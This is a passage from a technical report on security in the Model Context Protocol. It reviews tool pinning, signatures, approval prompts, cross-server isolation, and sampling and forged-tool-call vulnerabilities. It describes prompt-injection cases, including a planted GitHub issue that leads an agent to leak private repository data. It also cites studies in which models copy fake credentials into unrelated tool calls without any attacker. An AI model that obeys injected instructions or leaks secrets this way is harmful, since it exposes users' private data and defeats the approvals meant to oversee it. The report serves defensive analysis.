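These totals make pinning look more tiresome than it would be, because Ameur and colleagues count every tool separately, and one release in their collection added the same kind of argument to 37 tools. The collection contains 565 updates from one release to the next, so a host that asked once per update would have asked at most 565 times across all 39 packages, or about 14 times per package in 21 months. The questions would also be spread unevenly across packages. The official reference servers supplied more than half of the updates but account for only 109 of the 2,004 questions under full pinning.

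### What a signature proves

A hash shows that a definition has not changed since the user approved it, but a signature can also show who published it. The publisher computes the signature from the text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, combines signatures with version numbers. Its steps resemble those of pinning. The publisher signs each version of a definition, and the host checks the signature before it offers the tool to the model. According to Ameur and colleagues' summary of the scheme, the host also asks the user for approval again with every new version.

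A valid signature on a tool's description proves that the holder of a particular key published it and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the description is harmless, because an attacker can sign a poisoned description as easily as an honest one. It also does not prove that the tool's code does what the description says.

If postmark-mcp had used ETDI, its developer would have held the signing key. He could have shipped version 1.0.16 with the definition he had signed for 1.0.15, and every host would have accepted it because the signature was genuine and the text had not changed. If he had raised the definition's version number, hosts would have asked their users to approve a definition that was otherwise identical to the last one. Signing the whole package instead of the definition would only have confirmed that the extra line came from him.

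Signatures could have helped in a different way. A host that required Postmark's own key would have refused the package, which used Postmark's name, from the first version. But the user or her employer would have had to know which key to expect, and Postmark had released nothing on npm to compare it with. Many people also had no reason to require Postmark's key. Koi describes the developer as a software engineer who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects, so a signature in his name would have reassured them.

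Pinning the code to a specific version would have protected existing users better. If the programmer's settings name version 1.0.15, her laptop keeps running that version until she changes the entry. If they name only the package and fetch the latest release, the entry doesn't change when the malicious release comes out, so even the repaired Cursor doesn't ask her to approve it again. Pinning also delays security updates, so somebody has to review new releases and move to them. With a remote server, the user can't pin the version, because the operator can replace the code at any time without the host detecting the change.

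None of this is in the standard, and the changelog of the 2026-07-28 revision lists no signed definitions from ETDI or any other proposal. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions and every message. It is an individual Internet-Draft, first posted in March and revised in August, and it expires on 22 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. Its header lists its intended status as "Standards Track", which is Sharif's aim and gives the draft no standing.

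### Registries and attested admission

A registry could hold a reference copy of each tool definition, and hosts could compare it with what the server returns. The official MCP registry currently holds no tool definitions, so hosts can't use it this way. A registry can also warn users after a malicious release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, lists postmark-mcp from version 1.0.16 onwards. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after the release. A host that checked the database before starting a server would have stopped the copying that day, but could not have prevented the earlier losses.

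Under attested admission, the host approves a server rather than an individual tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that Metere's company built so its agent could use Google's mail, calendar and file servers. A server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address, giving its identity, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first call, the host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key's owner may vouch for that class of data, that the signature is valid and that the class is high enough for the task. The host also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. If the model proposes a tool not on the list, the host refuses the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server advertises that tool.

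An agent whose list allows only Gmail's reading and drafting tools cannot delete the mailbox, even if a prompt injection makes the model try. In Metere's tests, the software refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that a language model had generated to get past the list, and all 14,378 forged documents. Exact name matching and signature checks should refuse such inputs however they are generated, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as designed. None of the tests involved a server that became malicious after it was admitted.

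Metere says explicitly that the scheme does not cover this. The signed document identifies the server but does not include its tool definitions, so an admitted server could change a description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Metere leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring software, which would store a baseline for each tool and compare later versions with it. He also excludes a server that misbehaves within its permitted tools, as postmark-mcp did. Its mail-sending tool would have been on any sensible list of permitted tools, and it sent the blind copy as part of a permitted call.

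The scheme runs in Metere's own products, but it is not part of MCP. Metere wrote in his June 2026 paper that he had not yet submitted the extension to the maintainers, though in the acknowledgements he cites a companion proposal in the project's repository, SEP-2809 (a SEP is a formal proposal to change the specification). The changelog of the July revision does not list SEP-2809. Wider use would also require servers to publish the documents, and Metere says public servers do not. To reach Google's mail server, his agent uses a signed file on the host's side in place of the missing document.

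### Prompts before each call

If a changed tool gets past these checks, an approval prompt before the call may still stop it, but many hosts do not show one. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and software kits do by default when a model proposes an ordinary MCP call. Seven ask the user, one decides from the tool's annotations, and one leaves the decision to a second language model. The other 32 (16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 kits for building agents) have no approval step.

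Some server developers assume that the host will ask the user to approve destructive actions. According to its instructions, one server that controls mapping software skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server can ask the user a question through the host, but only if the host supports this. Among the servers that Yao and colleagues sampled, 168 tools ask by default before a destructive action such as deleting data or sending a message. If the host cannot pass the question on, 130 of these tools can still run. Of those, 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply. The specification does not define what a server should do when the host cannot pass the question on.

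When a prompt appears, it shows the call as the host sends it. A user of postmark-mcp would have seen the recipient, subject and text they expected, because the server added the blind copy after receiving the call. Prompts for local commands have a similar limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80, including some of the same cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

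For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. For at least one kind, 64 per cent said they did so often or very often. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for using the internet, outside interfaces or connected tools, at 36 per cent. Most MCP calls fall into the latter group. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly stricter about its actions (61 per cent, against 67 per cent of the rest). Those who knew of security incidents involving agents were less strict (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who didn't). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so these figures give only a rough idea of how common approvals without close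 review are.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and still approved 40 per cent of the seven. They were weighing the requests, since 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, about a third let it read private messages or bank transactions, and 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. No real money or mail was at stake, and no attacker had written the requests to look harmless, so the experiment does not show how often people would approve requests in a real attack.

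Yan's results suggest that fatigue, the usual explanation for careless approval, is only part of the problem. Practitioners interviewed or observed by researchers do report fatigue, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. But in Yan's study, fewer prompts did not make people stricter, at least over a session of a few minutes. A second group received 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had already cleared the routine actions, and it approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, each set to allow, forbid or ask. It chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back as prompts.

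Asking for approval more often also produces unnecessary prompts. Yao and colleagues calculate that, across the 25 applications they studied, 61 per cent of pairings between an application and a destructive tool have no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5 per cent if every host asked about any tool whose server had not labelled it read-only or non-destructive. But for harmless tools whose names or descriptions sound destructive, the share of pairings that produce a prompt would rise from 33 to 83 per cent. The rule also depends on servers labelling their tools honestly.

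What an approval prompt shows may matter more than how often it appears. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who habitually inspected diffs, which show which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, since careful developers may be more likely both to read diffs and to scrutinize risky actions. Still, a host that pins tool definitions can show a similar comparison when a tool changes, with the old description beside the new one and the new words marked.

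## Tool results from several servers in one context

Pinning definitions and code protects the programmer if a server changes, but not if a server that works as intended, such as her issue tracker, returns text written by a stranger.

### What the host knows about a result's origin

Under the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a tool result can contain text, images, audio, embedded files, links to other material, and structured data in a format the server has declared. The protocol's page on tools also recommends that clients pass error messages from failed calls to the model so that it can correct its next attempt.

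The host can reliably identify which server sent a result, because it runs a separate client for each server. But it often can't identify who wrote the text, because there is no standard field for authors. A list of twenty issues may arrive as a single block, with the programmer's own reports next to strangers'. A declared format helps with some tools, because a result that may contain only numbers leaves little room for instructions. It helps less with issues, which need free text to be useful.

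Suppose a stranger's comment on the tracker asks for design notes about an unreleased feature. If the model complies, it proposes a search of the private file store. The resulting `tools/call` request contains the tool's name and arguments, but it has no field for the passages that prompted the call. The host couldn't fill in such a field reliably anyway, because a model's output doesn't include a record of which parts of the context produced it. The comment may still be labeled "from the issue tracker", but no software checks that label when the call is sent. The file store receives a valid search from the programmer's own assistant, with her credentials, and returns the notes. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that injected text can steer an agent this way without violating access controls.

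The notes are then in the same context as the comment, and the model can copy or paraphrase either of them into its next call. GitHub's developers had to account for this when they designed security labels for their MCP server's results. According to their documentation on pkg.go.dev, a list of search results gets one label instead of one for each item because the agent can copy the items anywhere together once they share its context. A single private item therefore makes the whole result private. By the same reasoning, a host can determine that a context contains something private and something a stranger wrote, but not which of them influenced a particular call.

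The NSA complained in May 2026 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides no way to isolate services from one another. The protocol's July revision still leaves isolation to the host, and MCP's architecture page does not define what the boundaries between servers should block.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that the attacker can write, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails whatever the model outputs. Otherwise, preventing it depends on the model's judgement or on a user who reads the approval prompts.

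The programmer's assistant meets all three conditions. The file store holds private data, the tracker supplies text written by strangers, and the mailbox can send mail. The mailbox meets all three by itself, since anyone can write to it. The file store and the tracker are each fairly harmless alone, and connecting one does not make the other malicious.

The conditions therefore have to be checked for the whole session, meaning all the work that shares one context. MCP's maintainers agree in a post about tool annotations, which calls the risk profile "a property of the session, not of any single server". Their example is a mail-search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. The post also describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in a calendar event. A calendar server delivered the text, and a separate tool on the user's machine could run code. The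 maintainers say the code-running tool would have been just as dangerous if built into the host. In their view, MCP's contribution is to make such combinations easy to assemble.

Only the host can check for dangerous combinations of tools, because only it has the full list, but it would also need to know what each tool can do. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts the tools of public MCP servers by whether they can take in outside text, collect private data or disclose it, to find tools that would form a complete attack when combined.

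Willison's conditions are harder to apply than they look, mainly because a tool can meet the third in several ways. It can send data out by making any web request, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Every call to a remote server also delivers its arguments to whoever runs that server, so even the time-zone converter can leak data if the company running it is the attacker. The conditions also cover only data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy the programmer's notes needs only a comment that the model will read and a tool that can delete files.

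### The GitHub case

In the best-documented case, a single server met all three conditions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers used an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, and they opened one that contained instructions for an agent.

They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The pull request revealed details of the private repositories, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call by default, so in practice the attack depends on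 the user having chosen "always allow" or not reading the prompts. Invariant reports that many users choose "always allow".

A barrier between servers would not have helped, since the issue, the private data and the pull request all belonged to the same server. Invariant Labs instead proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, with software outside the model blocking calls to any other repository. This would have stopped the demonstration regardless of Claude's output, but it would also stop developers from using an agent to carry a fix from one project to another. Invariant recommended its own product for enforcing the rule.

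Invariant also argued that the flaw lay in the agent system and that GitHub could not fix it by changing the server alone. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began inspecting tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking credentials that would otherwise leak. This prevents a common and damaging kind of theft, but it would not have stopped this demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move house doesn't look like a password.

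In December, GitHub (2025) announced two more changes. By default, the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and certain kinds of hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them on. This brings what the model reads closer to what a person sees on the page, but it does not remove instructions written in visible text. The second change is an optional lockdown mode. For public repositories, it withholds issues, pull requests and comments whose authors don't have permission to change the code.

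Lockdown mode would have blocked the planted issue before it reached the model, so Invariant was partly wrong about what a server can do. The server has a record of who wrote each issue, which the host lacks, so it can remove the second of Willison's conditions for its own content. But the mode is a serious drawback for anyone who wants help with public bug reports. It would hide most of this week's issues, which the programmer asked about, since they presumably come from people who can't change her code. It also doesn't block strangers' text that arrives through her mailbox.

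The check behind lockdown mode later turned out to have an implementation bug in GitHub's server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the server as affected and rates the severity 6.0 out of 10. When several people used one copy of the server over HTTP, it looked up authors' permissions with the credentials of whoever had connected first. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, a wrong result could let an outsider's text reach the model.

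### MCP compared with direct function calls

A host that uses plain function calling also puts the results of all its tools into one context, so the same attacks should work there. To measure the difference, Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, assembled 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two prompt-injection benchmarks for agents, and wrote 137 specifically for MCP. They ran the scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on five MCP servers. Four of these handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the fifth was built to be hostile. For comparison, they gave the models tools with the same functions through direct calls, keeping the injected text, prompting strategy and delays the same.

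They also tested AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each set-up.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that a server provides | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server's output causing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
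| Instructions in a sampling request | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Attacks also succeeded more often when more servers were connected. The success rate was 47.8 per cent when the attacker's server was the only one, 58.4 per cent when it was one of two, 67.1 per cent when it was one of three, and 78.3 per cent when it was one of five. With five servers, the attacker also interfered with the other servers' operations 72.4 per cent of the time.

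Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's architecture makes attacks far more likely to succeed. They attribute the largest gap, in attacks across servers, to the lack of isolation between servers. But direct function calls have no isolation either, and they don't explain why the same text in the same model's context does three times as much harm when it arrives through MCP. They also don't define an attack "across servers" for a set-up without servers. The wrappers may have presented results to the model differently, in which case the study partly measured the effect of the wrappers.

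The two overall figures are also hard to reconcile with the rows above them. Any mix of the first three attack types that gives 26.4 per cent for direct calls would give at least 53.4 per cent for MCP, and including the sampling attacks would raise the MCP figure further. The discrepancy is small, but it means the two totals can't describe the same mix of attacks. When Maloyan and Namiot instead compare their MCP results with published results from existing benchmarks, they find an increase of only 7 to 15 percentage points.

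Their account of the protocol contains a clearer mistake. It shows a server declaring sampling (the feature for requesting output from the host's model) as a capability, and warns that a server could use sampling without declaring it. In Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2024), part of the first revision, the client declares sampling to indicate that it supports these requests. A host could still mishandle a request it supports, so the error doesn't invalidate the measured attacks. But the attacks matter less now that the July revision has deprecated sampling.

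All three models date from 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents. The doubling was measured on these older models and is unexplained, so it is not good evidence that MCP is more dangerous than calling the same tools directly. The rise with the number of servers is more plausible, because each additional server gives the attacker more tools to misuse and more data to find. MCP users are also likely to connect more tools from more sources, as Willison and the maintainers both observe, and that would make them less safe even if the protocol itself added no risk to any one tool.

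### Isolation levels and AttestMCP

The same study measured how restricting data flows between servers affects attack success and task completion. With no restrictions, as MCP allows by default, 61.3 per cent of cross-server attacks succeeded and the agents completed 94.2 per cent of their tasks. When the agent had to ask the user before moving data from one server to another, 31.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4 per cent of their tasks. When no data could move between servers, the rates fell to 8.7 and 61.8 per cent respectively.

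These figures are more useful than the comparison with direct calls, because they describe one MCP set-up at three settings and don't depend on the puzzling baseline. Asking the user lowered attack success by about 30 points and task completion by about 7. Moving from there to strict isolation lowered attack success by another 23 points and task completion by almost 26. The exact loss in completed tasks will differ elsewhere, since it depends on how many tasks need more than one server. Under strict isolation, the agent would certainly fail to answer the programmer's question.

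A written rule was a weak substitute for either. When Maloyan and Namiot told the model in its system prompt (the host's standing instructions) never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell only from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent.

AttestMCP combines isolation with several checks on identity. A certificate authority, which might be a vendor such as Anthropic or Cursor, signs a statement listing the kinds of features a server may offer. Every message carries a code that lets the recipient verify its sender and detect changes, and clients reject repeated or expired messages. Sampling requests identify the server they came from. Data may move between servers only if the user authorises it. Before the client had cached the certificate, the checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, which is negligible compared with the time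 a model takes to respond.

Only the last of these measures helps much with the programmer's problem. The tracker is legitimate and would hold a valid certificate, and its messages would pass every check even with the stranger's comment inside. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded to injections in content that a server had legitimately retrieved, and they say that a protocol cannot solve that problem.

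The results for AttestMCP also seem to come from a stricter system than the one described. By default, AttestMCP asks the user about flows between servers, and Maloyan and Namiot measured 31.7 per cent at that level of isolation. Yet they report 8.7 per cent for AttestMCP, exactly the figure for strict isolation. The identity checks could account for the difference, but the exact match suggests that the test either blocked every flow or assumed a user who refused every unwanted one. If it blocked every flow, the matching figure for completed tasks is 61.8 per cent, and the study has not shown that AttestMCP can be as safe as the strict setting while completing as many tasks as the looser one.

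Maloyan and Namiot say their measurements assume users who review the prompts carefully. Yan's experiment suggests this assumption is optimistic. Nobody tested AttestMCP against attackers who adapt to it, and the 2026-07-28 revision did not adopt it.

### Leaks without an attacker

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 on ordinary office and programming tasks, with eight honest servers and no attacker. The files, databases and web pages contained fake credentials, and software searched the models' later tool calls for those exact strings. The main benchmark had 3,615 runs.

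In some tasks the user asked the model to copy everything, which included the credentials. The tasks that asked for a summary, a report or a script that didn't need the credentials are more informative. Models still copied a credential somewhere it didn't belong in 11.5 per cent (GPT-5.2) to 41.3 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7) of these runs. Li and colleagues also counted copies between two locations on the same server, so not all of these leaks went from one server to another.

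Leakage depended more on the route the data took than on the model. When models read material in a web browser and saved it locally, every model copied credentials along with it in at least two thirds of runs, counting both kinds of task. Models almost never leaked a secret when they only worked near it. Li and colleagues suggest that a browser delivers a whole page at once, so the model has to filter the text itself, whereas a database query can leave out a column.

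Their results imply that Willison's first and third conditions are enough for an accidental leak. Someone who can already read the destination, such as a public page where the agent posts its reports, could obtain a credential without injecting anything. The second condition lets an attacker choose what leaks and when.

Li and colleagues got much better results from a written rule than Maloyan and Namiot did, at least with one model. Detailed instructions with examples cut GPT-5.4's rate of unnecessary leaks from 13.9 to 0.3 per cent, and it completed about as many tasks as before. The same instructions roughly halved MiniMax-M2.7's leaks, from 50.9 to 26.9 per cent of runs, including tasks that called for copying. A short privacy reminder made little difference to any model. Conditions were cooperative, with no text in the context that contradicted the rule. The study didn't compare MCP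 with direct function calls, so it can't show whether the protocol itself makes leaks more likely.

### What isolation would cost the programmer

MCP's designers want servers to be "highly composable", and the programmer needs them to be. She wants to know which of this week's issues her design notes already answer, which requires reading both the issues and the notes. Strict isolation prevents any single model from doing that. She could read the issues herself and type her own searches into a second conversation that has access only to the file store, but she would then be doing most of the work she wanted to hand over.

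If the host asked the user before passing data from one server to another, she could keep using the servers together but would have to answer a series of prompts. The first would show search terms the model had taken from an issue. She could approve or refuse the search quickly, but she would have little basis for deciding, because a search prompted by a stranger's request for her notes can look just like one prompted by a real bug.

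It would be easier to let the model read everything and restrict what it can send. The model doesn't need to send mail or post to the tracker to answer her question, so the host could withhold those tools for the rest of the conversation. A hostile comment could then distort the answer or waste her time, but it could not leak the notes as long as the host also refused to load images or web addresses that the model put in its answer. GitHub separates reading from writing in a similar way in its own automated workflows. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, these run the MCP server in read-only mode and pass any changes to a separate job with its own permissions.

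The host can also keep some text away from the model. AI Engineer notes that ordinary code can coordinate several servers without putting every intermediate result into the context. Such a program could search the notes for each issue's title and give the model only a list of matching files. However, a developer has to foresee the task to write the program, and people use agents largely for unforeseen tasks.

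None of these arrangements helps much once the programmer asks the assistant to reply to the people who reported the issues, using what it found in her notes. The assistant must then post private text to a public page after reading strangers' comments, the same sequence of calls as in the GitHub demonstration. Software that looks only at the sequence must block both or allow both. The difference is which sentences from her notes she is willing to publish, and the host can find that out only by showing her the full reply before posting it.

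## Messages whose sender is not verified

In the GitHub demonstration, the planted issue arrived as tool output, and the host could label it as such. Hosts give each message they send to the model a label, called a role, that marks it as coming from the user, the model or a tool. Training a model to favour the user's messages helps only if these labels are correct. But MCP's sampling feature lets a server choose the label for its own text. In the summer of 2026, three companies fixed agent software that ran tools without properly checking that a model had called them or a person had approved them.

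### Servers that borrow the host's model

In sampling, a server requests a completion, meaning output from the host's model. This lets the server's developer use a language model without paying for one. For example, if the programmer wants to convert "nine o'clock on the first Tuesday after Easter, Lisbon time", the time-zone company's server could use her host's model to work out the date.

When a server requests a response from the model, the server writes the messages that the model is to answer. In the example request in the first revision of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, the server's message has the role "user", so the model would receive the server's text under the label that normally marks the user's own words. The host can identify the source because it runs a separate client for each server, but the model can't unless the host changes the label or adds an explanation.

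The harm this can do depends on what else the host gives the model. A host that answers each sampling request in an empty context, without tools, gives the company little more than some free text. But a server can also request that the host include context from that server or from all connected servers. If the host included context from all of them, the model could receive the programmer's design notes along with the company's instructions, and its answer would go back to the company. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers deprecated both options in the 2025-11-25 revision, but the options may remain in the standard for as long as sampling does. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks through sampling requests succeeded more often than any other kind.

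### What hosts showed their users

MCP relies on the user to catch a harmful sampling request. The first revision, the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the current revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contain the same advice for hosts. A person SHOULD always be able to deny a request. Applications SHOULD make requests easy to review, let the user read and edit the prompt before it goes to the model, and let the user review the response before it goes to the server. None of this is required, and each revision leaves the interface to the implementer.

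Reviewing the prompt lets the programmer notice text that someone else wrote in her name. Reviewing the response does more to protect her notes, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce an answer that contains private material.

Most users saw neither screen, because few hosts supported sampling. SEP-2577, the Model Context Protocol maintainers' proposal to deprecate sampling, reports this low uptake and attributes it partly to how hard sampling is to build correctly. Human approval is the first difficulty it lists. The safeguard may therefore have protected people mainly by discouraging hosts from offering sampling. The proposal doesn't record what the few supporting hosts displayed. A host that displayed nothing would still have complied with the standard, so by the earlier test the missing review is a flaw in the protocol.

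### Requests that arrive only as replies

Before July 2026, a server that needed something in the middle of a call could open its own request to the client while the call was still active, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains. The 2026-07-28 revision no longer supports this. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the replacement, which servers MUST use:

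1. The client sends a call, such as a time to convert.
2. The server replies that it needs input and lists its requests. It can add a token that records how far it has got.
3. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again, with the answers and the unchanged token attached.
4. The server finishes the job or asks for something else.

A server can therefore no longer decide when to send a request. If the programmer's assistant doesn't call the time-zone tool, the company can't put a question to her or her model. Each request also belongs to a particular call, so the host can show her what the server was doing when it sent the request. The host can refuse by not repeating the call.

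The new pattern does not restrict what a request contains. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* shows that, in the Python software kit, a server can still return a sampling request with text that carries the user's role. The pattern also does not guarantee that the user asked for the call, because the model decides when to use a tool and the server's own description influences that decision.

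The user may not see the request either. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the client in the Ruby SDK answers such requests automatically once the host's developer has registered code to handle them. The developer decides whether that code asks the user first.

The token also creates a smaller problem in the other direction, because a dishonest client could alter the token the server gave it before sending it back. A server that relies on the token for anything important, such as to record whether the user has already agreed to a payment, needs a way to detect changes.

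### While old implementations run

Sampling will be around for some time. The maintainers deprecated it mainly because few people used it and it was hard to implement, although they also called it the most security-sensitive of the three features they were retiring. New implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it, but existing ones can keep using it, and the deprecation doesn't change how it behaves. No revision released before 28 July 2027 can drop it, and the maintainers may keep it longer. SEP-2577 also assumes that each revision will be supported for a year after its release, so clients and servers on an older revision could go on sampling after a newer one has dropped it.

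The software kits also preserve the old behaviour. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the Python kit still implements every deprecated feature, with a warning. When a server built with the Ruby kit talks to an older client, the kit by default converts each returned request into an old-style one, ties it to the client's original call and stops after eight rounds. An honest server that uses the kit therefore behaves almost as the new revision requires, but a hostile server doesn't have to use it. A host gets the full benefit of the July change only when it stops accepting the older revisions.

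The maintainers suggest that servers that need a language model should connect to a model vendor directly. This keeps the company's text away from the programmer's model. However, whatever the programmer sends in a call may go to a vendor she didn't choose, and her host cannot show her the prompt.

### Tool calls that no model had made

An agent framework repeatedly sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool call in the reply and adds the result to the conversation. Because the framework acts on what the conversation contains, someone who can add a message that appears to come from the model may be able to trigger a tool call.

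Four vulnerabilities of roughly this kind, in products from Amazon, Google and Vercel, became public between 20 July and 4 August 2026. Amazon credits Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber with reporting its flaw. On 5 August, the two researchers presented an attack they call CoreBreak. The security company Straiker lists their talk as being about stealing credentials through agents.

Amazon's flaw was in Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents for customers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that the service could act on a tool call in a message the caller had supplied. An authenticated user could therefore run a tool without involving the model or the security controls attached to it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) gives the severity as 8.6 out of 10. Amazon's servers now reject tool calls a caller places in the final message, and customers didn't have to install anything.

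*CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents, handled confirmations of tool calls. The kit did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. An attacker who could add events to a session's history could therefore forge a confirmation and run a tool. Google rated the flaw 9.3, or critical, and OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists version 2.5.0 of the Python kit as fixed.

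Two flaws were in adapters that connect Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. Each agent works in a sandbox and reaches the host's tools through a relay. The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line appeared to identify it as an approved helper. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency, could therefore use the host's tools to look up secrets or deploy software. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, for Codex, and Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) both give a severity of 6.3. The repaired relay accepts a request only if it matches the tool name and input of a call that the model was observed to make, and each authorization is short-lived and works once. The Codex fix came in version 1.0.29. The OpenCode record names 1.0.28 as the repaired version but lists all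 versions before 1.0.29 as affected, so 1.0.29 is the safer choice.

The ratings are not very useful for ranking the products, because each is based on a different kind of attacker. Google's score is for an attacker on the network who needs no account, but the risk is much lower for an application that lets nobody else write to its session history. To exploit Amazon's flaw, an attacker had to be an authenticated user, and to exploit Vercel's, an attacker needed hostile code already running in the sandbox.

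By the test used earlier, all four are implementation bugs, because MCP doesn't cover how a host decides that its model has made a call, and the vendors fixed their products without any change to the standard. But an MCP server can't make up for such a bug in a host. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a `tools/call` request carries no evidence that a model proposed it or that a person approved it. The mapping software's server, which skips its own confirmation because it assumes hosts ask first, would carry out a forged call like any other.

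Some framework developers leave this check to whoever builds the application. *Trusted Message History*, a page in the documentation for the Strands Agents kit, states that an agent treats its history as trusted input and that developers should build that history only from their own application. This rule is reasonable for a library, whose developers can't know where an application gets its data, but harder to defend for a hosted service that exists to accept messages from callers. The page also warns that removing forged tool calls isn't enough, because a forged tool result can still mislead the model about what a tool returned.

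Training a model to refuse harmful requests, or giving it stricter standing instructions, has no effect on a tool call that the model never sees. A good score on a prompt-injection test doesn't show that an agent is safe from such calls. Amazon's flaw let a caller run only the tools that the customer had configured, a limit set outside the model, so an agent with few tools exposed little. Human approval is no protection either if the software accepts a record of an approval that nobody gave, as happened with Google's flaw.

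Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) reports Ivgi and Ingber's recommendations, which follow from this. Redpanda sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The researchers reportedly want frameworks to reject tool calls written by a caller, check permissions when a tool runs, and give agents less inherited authority. They also want each tool call tied to the exact model output and authorization behind it. Amazon's repair does the first of these, and Vercel's comes close to the last.

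### What signed messages would add

MCP could instead require the sender to sign each message. Sharif's draft and AttestMCP both propose some form of message authentication, but the 2026-07-28 revision has none and relies on the encrypted connection. To protect against old messages as well as forged ones, the sender would sign the content together with an expiry time and a number it never uses again. The recipient would check the signature against a key it already trusts and reject the message if it has expired or its number has appeared before. The recipient could delete each number once its message has expired.

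Encryption protects a message between the two ends of a connection, but many organisations put a gateway between the host and the server that can read and change messages. A signature would let the server detect such changes. A stored copy of the signed message would also let an investigator establish later which key had signed a call, which an ordinary log entry can't establish.

The July redesign of the Model Context Protocol lets operators run many copies of a server without shared storage, according to its release post. This makes replay protection harder, because a copy can recognise a repeated number only if it has seen the number itself or can look it up in a shared list. Operators would have to bring back some shared storage or accept that a message could succeed once at each copy until it expired.

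Replay protection also wouldn't prevent every repeated action. Under the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client that loses its connection while waiting for a reply must send the request again under a new identifier. If the connection broke after the mail server sent the programmer's message, the second request would be genuine and freshly signed, and her correspondent could get the message twice.

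For sampling, a signature would mostly confirm which server sent the request, which the host already knows. The misleading part is the role label inside the message, and the company would sign that label along with everything else. The host would still have to stop presenting the company's words as the programmer's.

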